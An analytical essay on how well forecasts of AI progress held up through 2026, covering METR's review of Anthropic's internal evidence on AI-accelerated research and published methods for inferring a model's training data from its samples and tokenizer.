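On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who had come third in AI Digest's forecasting survey, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

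Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about three weeks later, and METR estimated its horizon at roughly 12 hours. Going from five hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and going from five to 12 takes about 1.3, so on this estimate more than half of the progress Cotra had expected in a year had already happened. Twelve hours was still below the 24 she had forecast, but by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

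METR's estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter, since its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that interval, Opus 4.6 would be barely better than Opus 4.5, and at the top it would already have passed the 40 hours that Cotra thought unlikely for December. She relied more on the results for individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours, but doubted that anyone could build the tasks to measure it.

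### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known overestimate is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might develop until it automates its own research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the preliminary figure to about 75%. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality, and at 75% it takes 16. Todd, citing *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

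Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was at 66% of the pace shown in the scenario's accompanying graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a central forecast from the model behind the graph. The average also depends on how the results are combined. Averaging over categories gives about 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, though the authors trust the second method less.

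Todd adds that the scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and that their median dates were later. They therefore thought the scenario was more likely to be too fast than too slow. They have since come to expect faster progress. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

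Other forecasters overestimated progress in 2025 because they expected too much from a change in training. Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that much more reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour time horizon by the summer. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, but that the larger training runs had produced no very large jump. Epoch AI's review reports that its writer was also too optimistic, having expected after o3's sudden success that FrontierMath scores would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

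### How well did company leaders do?

Unlike outside forecasters, the heads of AI companies know what their companies train on and which models they have yet to release. Their record might therefore suggest how much such knowledge helps with forecasting. Todd thinks they did best, though they were a little too optimistic. He says someone who took their "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well.

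*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, gives a much harsher verdict. By September 2026, the site had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks and marked only one correct, the Olympiad gold medal. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's much older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

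The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions and counts those that come true after their deadline as misses, while Todd allows a delay of up to a year. Both verdicts can be fair, because a leader can be right about where the technology is going but give too early a date.

Even on Todd's account, the leaders' success may owe little to inside information. They have a reason to sound optimistic whatever they know, because they want to impress investors and customers, and optimistic forecasts looked accurate in a period of fast progress. In the LEAP results, Murphy and colleagues also found only small differences between the forecasts of people from industry, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. But few of the industry members may have known about an unreleased model, and those who did may not have felt free to use that knowledge.

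In one case a leader did give a useful hint. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem and might need a year or a year and a half. Reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Panellists who thought an AI solution likely often cited this remark, while those who thought it unlikely mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, produced the solution about 20 months after the remark. The panel's median forecast of 10% by 2027 shows that most members gave the hint little weight.

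### Why the forecasts missed

Todd mainly blames the way he read public trends. He had not fully appreciated that steady progress can multiply a low score instead of adding a few points to it. The same progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% can raise it from 10% to 20%, but he was expecting something closer to 12%. For example, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. The panel's reference score was 19% at the time, so his forecast implied less than one doubling in 16 months. The best score had doubled more than three times in the preceding year, from 2% to about 19%.

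Todd's other error was to doubt that a recent speed-up would last. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would continue or progress would return to its earlier rate. Todd often chose a figure about halfway between what the two rates implied, but the faster trend continued. Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours in case the faster trend was real.

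A small change in the assumed trend has a large effect on such a forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4. A five-hour horizon would grow to about 23 hours after a year under the old estimate and to 40 under the new one. He didn't need inside information for this revision, which he based on METR's improved test, results for newly released models and a closer look at existing measurements.

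Wrong guesses about company behaviour had a smaller effect on these scorecards. The Cybench respondents, for example, expected companies to hide good results. The argument that Greenblatt considered depended on how much reinforcement learning companies would do and how well it would work. Companies did expand it greatly, so the mistake was mostly about how well it would work. These errors are more closely related to secrecy, because a company's staff would have known its training and publication plans and might have seen early results.

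Outside forecasters lacked some relevant facts. When Cotra made her forecast, Anthropic was three weeks from releasing Opus 4.6 and had presumably finished most of its training. The LEAP panel did not know how Mythos Preview would score. Undisclosed facts can also make it hard to judge a forecast's accuracy afterwards. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had carried out a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, but they could not rule one out because companies reveal so little about training compute.

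None of these causes fully explains the surprise in mathematics. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. A list of OpenAI's training data might not have corrected this belief about how abilities develop. The models that solved those problems in 2026 probably didn't exist when he made his forecasts in the summer of 2025, so no company could have shown him their scores.

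Todd's account is good evidence that secrecy is not the whole explanation. He says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, although the companies were no more open with him than before. But the causes overlap, because whether a faster trend will last depends partly on what companies are training next, and someone who had seen the next model's scores would have had less need to choose a figure halfway between two trends.

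### Why the cost of secrecy is hard to measure

No study has isolated how much forecasting error comes from undisclosed training data. The obvious experiment would divide similar forecasters into two groups, tell one group what a coming model was trained on, and compare their errors after its release. A company would have to give outsiders some of its most valuable secrets before a launch, and the experiment would have to cover many launches because a single result could be luck. For a question about the best score from any company, such as the FrontierMath one, several rivals would have to cooperate. Liu and colleagues could compare predictions made with and without information about training data for 92 models only because those models were open, and they tested statistical predictors, not people.

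Forecasters' own explanations of their errors are likely to understate the effect of secrecy, though nobody knows by how much. While forecasters can recognise a mistake in their arithmetic, they can't list a fact that is still secret among the causes of an error. Todd, for example, may have misread the FrontierMath trend and also lacked information about training data that would have corrected him, but his review could mention only the misreading.

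OpenAI's announcement of o3 allows a rough comparison of forecasts made before and after a new result was disclosed. Epoch AI reports that in AI Digest's survey, the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. A single new score seems to have reduced the error by about two thirds. However, different people may have answered before and after, and a test result is more direct evidence of ability than a description of training data would be. The disclosed score was also slightly misleading, which may partly explain why the later forecasts were too high. OpenAI had measured about 24%, but the highest score Epoch AI obtained for o3 was 18.7%.

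### Which forecasts get scored

The timing of a scorecard can make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. Suppose someone predicts that the best score on a benchmark will be 50% at the end of the year. If a model scores 60% in June, the forecast is already too low, but nobody can be sure a forecast is too high until December. A review published before the deadline will therefore find mostly underestimates. Cotra reviewed her forecast ten months early because it already seemed too low, and in October Todd reviewed forecasts for the end of 2026. He thinks his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high, but his review came too early to confirm that.

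Measured accuracy also depends on whose forecasts are counted. AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and social media, so they already followed AI closely, and they expected faster progress than most people. Todd and AI 2027 assessed their own predictions. All of them published embarrassing errors, but forecasters who never review their predictions leave no record of their accuracy.

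Some results also understate what AI could do at the time. The RE-Bench result in Epoch AI's review came from Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them, which would have made a nearly perfect forecast an underestimate.

These scorecards provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of politics or society. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters close to the AI safety community have done much better on capabilities than on politics and culture. *AI 2027*, for example, had China centralising its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek and its rivals still compete with each other. AI Digest's respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

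Most of the recent forecasts also cover the same two years, in which many abilities improved together. Anyone who expected the faster trend to continue would have been right about mathematics, programming and long software tasks at once, so the dozens of scored forecasts are much less informative than the same number spread over several decades, some with slowdowns.

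## How much would inside information help?

A new model's developers are best placed to predict its capabilities. They know its data composition, its training compute and the skills they are training it for, and they can test the same data on small models first. If their forecasts are still wrong, an outsider who learned all these facts would be wrong too, so developers' errors set a rough limit on how much disclosure could improve outsiders' predictions. A more direct test came in 2026, when Anthropic gave METR access to confidential records and many forecasters changed their predictions after reading the results.

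### How well can developers predict their own models?

OpenAI described forecasts of this kind in its technical report on GPT-4. It had used much smaller runs to predict the model's final loss and its results on some of HumanEval's short programming problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts that, for the programming forecast, OpenAI fitted a curve to models that used about a thousandth of the compute and extended it to GPT-4's scale. The average result followed the curve, but on some individual problems larger models did worse than smaller ones. OpenAI reported only a few such forecasts, so we can't judge from them how accurate its predictions were in general.

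Test scores are harder to predict than loss, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the reason. The team tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Each family included models of several sizes, or copies saved at several points in training, so the team could check how closely the result on each question tracked training compute.

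Scoring a multiple-choice question takes several steps. A language model gives a probability to any text that might follow the question, including each of the listed answers. The tester ignores everything except the listed answers and works out what share of their combined probability belongs to the right one:

$$\text{share of right answer} = \frac{p(\text{right answer})}{\sum_i p(\text{answer } i)}$$

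The model then gets the point if the right answer has the largest share, and nothing otherwise. An invented example shows how a better model can lose a point.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of wrong answer A | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of wrong answer B | 1% | 0.5% |
| Probability of wrong answer C | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of the right answer | 40% | 40% |
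| Result | Correct | Incorrect |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model did, an improvement that a scaling law can predict. But it also now gives one of the wrong answers a higher probability than the right one, so the right answer's share of the probability across the answer choices stays the same and the model gets the question wrong.

On ARC Challenge's school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability models gave to the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. When they measured the right answer's share of the probability given to all the listed answers, the correlation was that high on only 40% of the questions. Marking each response as right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and the other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. To predict a score, a developer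 therefore also has to predict how much probability a larger model will give to the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues think it may be possible to fit scaling laws to those probabilities as well.

The models came from open projects, so secrecy can't explain these results. Two of the families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, were trained on the same public collection of text. A third, INCITE, behaved slightly differently from the other families, and the team suspected that benchmark questions had got into its training data. Disclosure does help people find that sort of problem.

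### Fitting scores directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, are more optimistic. Developers often forecast in two stages, first predicting the loss or a similar measure from compute and then predicting the score from that measure. Meta did this for Llama 3. An error in the first stage carries over into the second, so the Apple team skipped the middle step and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

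$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $Q$ is the model's accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and $C$ is the training compute. The constants $A$ and $\alpha$ differ between benchmarks. The team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curve to the smaller runs, and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The error was 0.7 points on ARC Challenge, 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K's school maths problems.

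Suppose a company's trial model scores 40% and the company is about to use 6.7 times as much compute. The formula gives a score of about 50% if $\alpha$ is 0.15 and about 57% if it is 0.25. The company can measure $\alpha$ by training a few small models on its own data. An outsider who knew the formula, the trial score and the compute would still have to guess $\alpha$.

Liu and colleagues used a description of each model's data and architecture, but their predictions for HumanEval were still off by almost 7 points. The two studies tested different models over different ranges, so their errors aren't strictly comparable. But the contrast suggests that a company's trial runs on its own data help a forecaster considerably more than a description of that data.

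The Apple results are consistent with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who looked at single questions. An average over hundreds of questions is much steadier because some of the unexpected mistakes cancel out. When fitting the curve, the Apple team left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because they were too erratic. A developer whose small models can't yet do a task at all would therefore have nothing to fit, which is when a new skill is most surprising. The extrapolation also covered a short range, whereas a company may want to predict a model with hundreds of times the compute of its trial runs.

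### Predicting which dataset is better

Companies usually choose training data by testing the candidates on small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) checked how often the dataset that produces the best small model also produces the best larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, which included several versions of the same collection with the code removed or with stricter filtering. They repeated every run with different random settings and compared the resulting 1,050 models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

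Tests on models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This method is useful because the small models need only about 2% of the larger model's compute. But 25 datasets make 300 pairs, and the predictions would be wrong for about 60 of them, even though the researchers had access to every document. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes, but none was more accurate for the same amount of compute.

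Some of the remaining error is due to chance. When the team trained the same large model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text, scores on most tasks could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Nobody can predict this variation, however much they know about the data.

The difficulty also varied greatly between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, Magnusson and colleagues could identify the better datasets using models with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute. On BoolQ, predictions beat trivial guesses only when they came from partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models. Several forecasts improved when the team measured only the probability that small models gave to the right answer, as Schaeffer and colleagues' account would suggest. With such measures, the team could predict the better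 dataset for HumanEval more than 80% of the time using 0.01% of the compute.

A published list of training data sources would not be enough for an outsider to choose between two datasets. The outsider would need the text itself and enough chips to train small models on it, or the results of the company's own trials. All these studies also cover only pretraining, so they don't test how well a developer can predict the effects of reinforcement learning.

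### What Anthropic let METR see

METR's November assessment shows what outsiders can learn when a company gives them much more than a description of its training data. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's research and interviewed around 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it received. The data included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. An outsider trying to predict Anthropic's next release would want almost all of this data.

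*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions. It had less independence two months earlier, when Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

The assessment covered how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. It did not try to predict a particular model's scores. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Some of the evidence was a trend in Anthropic's capability index, and the estimate depends a good deal on which models the trend includes.

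| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, including confidential evidence | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising) |
| Anthropic's index, with its newest internal models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
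| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval is too narrow for forecasting. As Brinsa explains, it allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the newest models.

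METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Access to one company's records wouldn't be enough to choose between these explanations, because the comparison also depends on what the other companies did.

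### What the internal models add

Anthropic's released models had seemed to show a jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz was sceptical of this reading, though he considers it valid given the public data. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out. METR plotted each of these models at the date when most Anthropic employees could start using it. Adding the newest ones raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

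The two readings lead to very different forecasts. At the old rate of about 15.5 points per year on Anthropic's index, a forecaster would expect a gain of about 8 points in six months. At 1.9 times that rate, the gain would be about 15 points, and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 times gives gains from about 9 to 22 points. The internal scores were therefore good reason to expect faster progress, but a forecaster could not use them to predict the rate precisely.

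A mixture of the two readings also fits. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph in several ways. A one-off jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the data quite well. On two dates the graph shows both an internal model and a released one, and the internal model scores 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, a lead of about three weeks at the recent pace. Someone who had seen the internal score on those dates would have known only slightly more about the current level of ability. Seeing such scores over many months would help more, because they show the direction of the trend.

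### Two versions of a risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report offers an unusual chance to compare what a company tells the public with what it tells a trusted outsider. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

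The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but much less informative. A reader who had to put a number on "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have chosen 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested "roughly 2" as a more informative wording. Anthropic could have used that wording without revealing anything about its training data or methods.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models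 had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outside forecasters could not see the evidence behind that expectation.

But inside evidence can be weak. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this argument relied heavily on non-public material, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing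 reply as a negative one. METR was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

### Who changed their forecasts?

Few outsiders saw the evidence behind METR's November estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and future forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could say it had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But readers couldn't examine the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

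METR's conclusions were still enough to change several prominent forecasts. Lifland and colleagues worked out that the report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. When they had last updated their forecasts, less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4% in even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo had also put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" arriving before 2029, which is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. After the report, all the team's forecasters expected it to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. They named METR's report as the largest of their reasons for the change.

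Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. METR's figure was also well above the forecast of Greenblatt, who, according to Mowshowitz, had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Mowshowitz made only minor changes. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying publicly for some time that progress was accelerating. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. In his view, forecasters who were surprised in November should have believed the companies sooner. That may be too harsh, since companies preparing to sell shares have reasons to exaggerate. But his argument suggests that METR's report was valuable partly because it independently checked a public claim, so inside access can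 help forecasters even when it reveals no new secrets.

Greenblatt had estimated in April how much one such confirmation would change his forecast, after Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he took the strict version of this claim to mean that AI helped as much as having every employee work four times as fast. If that were true, his median estimate for when AI could fully take over coding at a company would fall from four years away to about 1.3. He thought the strict claim very unlikely and called for better surveys, preferably by a third party. He also guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their forecasts if the true figure were lower than they believed.

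These revisions show how much the new information changed the forecasts, but not whether it made them more accurate. Lifland and colleagues' new dates are in 2027, so nobody can score them yet. If METR's estimate of the pace is too high, the information will have made their forecasts worse.

### Why the same facts lead to different forecasts

Forecasting from a company's internal figures also requires a theory of how research works. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were exact, forecasters would disagree about what it meant for the pace of progress.

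In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt assumes that progress in algorithms depends on labour and on computing power for experiments:

$$\text{progress in algorithms} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

He also assumes that better algorithms account for two thirds of overall AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. If labour becomes $L$ times as fast and nothing else changes, overall progress speeds up by a factor of $\tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$. By this formula, a 5.3-fold gain in labour would double the pace of progress, and a 12-fold gain would almost triple it.

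Cotra starts from similar assumptions but concludes that doubling the pace of progress takes about a 10-fold productivity gain. Her initial calculation gives a range of 4 to 9, which she raises because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, making each further improvement harder. On her reasoning, the staff's figure of 12 fits METR's estimate of about twice the earlier pace fairly well. In April, Anthropic had implied that a doubling would take a gain of about 40-fold. A forecaster who knew the staff's productivity exactly could therefore have predicted anything from a modest acceleration to a near-tripling, depending on whose formula they used.

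Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff could not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR's guess was about 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% overstates AI's contribution. Training compute does not include research compute, which a company uses to test its ideas. If AI lets researchers design and program twice as many experiments, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to run them. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress in algorithms. If research compute stayed the same, doubling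 progress would take about 3.5 times the labour.

When labour and compute grow by the same factor, their exponents imply that 55% of the combined effect comes from labour and 45% from compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, which is why Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. The calculation assumes that Anthropic could expand its research compute as fast as AI expanded its labour. If chips were scarce or expensive, the company would have added less compute, and AI's share would be larger. One could also credit AI with the extra compute, because Anthropic would have had less reason to buy it without all the new experiments.

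The disagreement affects what outsiders should watch. If research compute accounts for more than a third of the acceleration, Anthropic needs many more chips to keep speeding up, and public records contain some evidence of its purchases. If AI's help accounts for most of the acceleration, the next change in pace depends mainly on how good the company's newest internal model is at research, and outsiders may not learn that until months later.

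## What do released models reveal about their training data?

Outsiders can look for traces of a model's training data in the model itself. They can collect text it generates without a prompt, study how it divides words into tokens, test whether particular documents were in its training data, and find the date after which it answers few questions about the news correctly. Researchers have checked several of these methods on open models whose data are public. But the most informative methods usually need access that companies don't offer for their leading models.

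### Sampling a model's text

A pretrained model given no text to continue should produce roughly the mix of web pages, code and books that it learned from. Liu and colleagues used this idea to fill gaps in their records of open models. They gave each model only the token that marks the start of a document and collected 5,000 to 10,000 samples. GPT-4o mini then discarded incoherent samples, picked out code, web pages and academic writing in that order, and finally separated books from reference works. Its labels matched a human's on 86% of 258 documents.

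The team checked the method on models trained on three open collections of text. For web pages, the share in the samples had a correlation of 0.916 with the true share, where 1 would mean the two rose exactly in step. The correlation was lower for other types of text.

| Type of text | Correlation between sampled and true share |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.92 |
| Reference works | 0.83 |
| Academic writing | 0.82 |
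| Code | 0.68 |
| Books | 0.37 |

The weak result for code is unfortunate, because the share of code was among the most useful facts for predicting scores. A correlation of 0.68 accounts for less than half of the variation. Even a high correlation doesn't show that the estimated shares are correct, since a method that always reported half the true share would have a correlation of 1. The test also covered only three collections, so each type of text had just three true values. The method may have done well on web pages partly because it could distinguish RefinedWeb, which consists of web pages, from the two more mixed collections.

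Samples can also lean towards one part of the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gives the example of DFM Decoder, which mostly generates Danish text when given no prompt. Of its samples, 11% contained a passage of at least 50 tokens from a Danish collection, and 1.9% contained one from the other collection the researchers checked.

Chat models behind a company's interface are much harder to sample. The interface wraps each request in a chat format, with markers showing where the user's turn begins and ends, so an outsider can't make the model generate text from a blank context. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found that models in this format often respond to a vague opening by asking what the user wants. They therefore prompted 16 open models without the format, using neutral openings such as "Actually,"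 and collected 256,000 samples.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their samples and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama models wrote literature most often, but in only 9.1% of samples, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. The gpt-oss results fit OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, which describes a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. But outsiders can't check these percentages against the actual makeup of the training data, and post-training has probably changed what the models write. How often a model writes about a topic is also a poor guide to its skill in that topic. The gpt-oss models wrote about law in less than 0.2% of samples, yet Kwon and Zou note that they don't necessarily do worse on legal benchmarks.

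An open model's chat format can help expose its post-training data. Developers usually introduce the format's markers only in post-training, so a model given only the marker that opens a user's turn tends to write something like a post-training example. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) drew a million such samples from OLMo 2 and searched its published post-training data for the example closest in meaning to each. One sample repeated an arithmetic problem and its correct answer but changed some of the wrong options. A letter-by-letter comparison would have missed this match, and the team estimated that it would have found less than a tenth of the repeated material.

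The method also recovered reinforcement learning problems from another open model. It doesn't work directly on closed models, because their users don't control the markers. If an outsider could apply it to GPT-6 Astra, they might see which skills OpenAI had trained it on, which would be more useful for a forecast than knowing the share of web text.

### Reading the mixture from the tokenizer

Companies have often published a closed model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so that customers can estimate the cost of a request. Most tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It then repeats the process tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer contains the merges in order, and this order depends on what was in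 the sample.

Suppose a company builds a tokenizer from English text and computer code, and an outsider wants to know the share of code, $c$. The outsider counts how often four pairs occur in separate samples of English and code. The numbers here are invented.

| Pair | Times per 1,000 characters of English | Times per 1,000 characters of code | Place in the merge list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 0 | 40 | 1st |
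| t and h | 30 | 10 | 2nd |
| Semicolon and new line | 0 | 20 | 3rd |
| i and n | 25 | 5 | 4th |

Each pair must have been at least as common in the company's mixture as the one below it:

$$40c \ge 30(1-c) + 10c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \ge 0.5$$

$$30(1-c) + 10c \ge 20c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \le 0.75$$

$$20c \ge 25(1-c) + 5c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \ge 0.625$$

The order of four merges shows that code made up between 62.5% and 75% of the mixture. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to thousands of merges and up to 116 kinds of text, recounting the pairs after each merge. An outsider's samples never match the company's exactly, so some of the inequalities will conflict, and the method finds the shares that violate them least.

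The method was very accurate on tokenizers that the researchers had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. With five types of text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), it was about 1.3 points, compared with about 20 for random guesses. The errors grow if the outsider's samples are unlike the company's. When the researchers counted pairs in Wikipedia for tokenizers built from web text, the typical error for ten languages rose to 1.7 points.

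The team then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. GPT-2's merge list begins with a space followed by "t", while GPT-3.5's begins with two spaces, which are common in indented code.

| Tokenizer | Code | Books | Languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7% | 15.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 7.4% | 39.0% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% | 17.4% | 3.7% |
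| Gemma (Google) | 25.9% | 12.8% | 28.4% |

These percentages describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that the training data for its first Llama model was 4.5% books and 82% web text. Hayase and colleagues estimated 23.1% books and 11.3% web text from the tokenizer. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture with many more books. GPT-3.5's tokenizer is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had begun to care about code, but not that code made up 63% of the model's training data.

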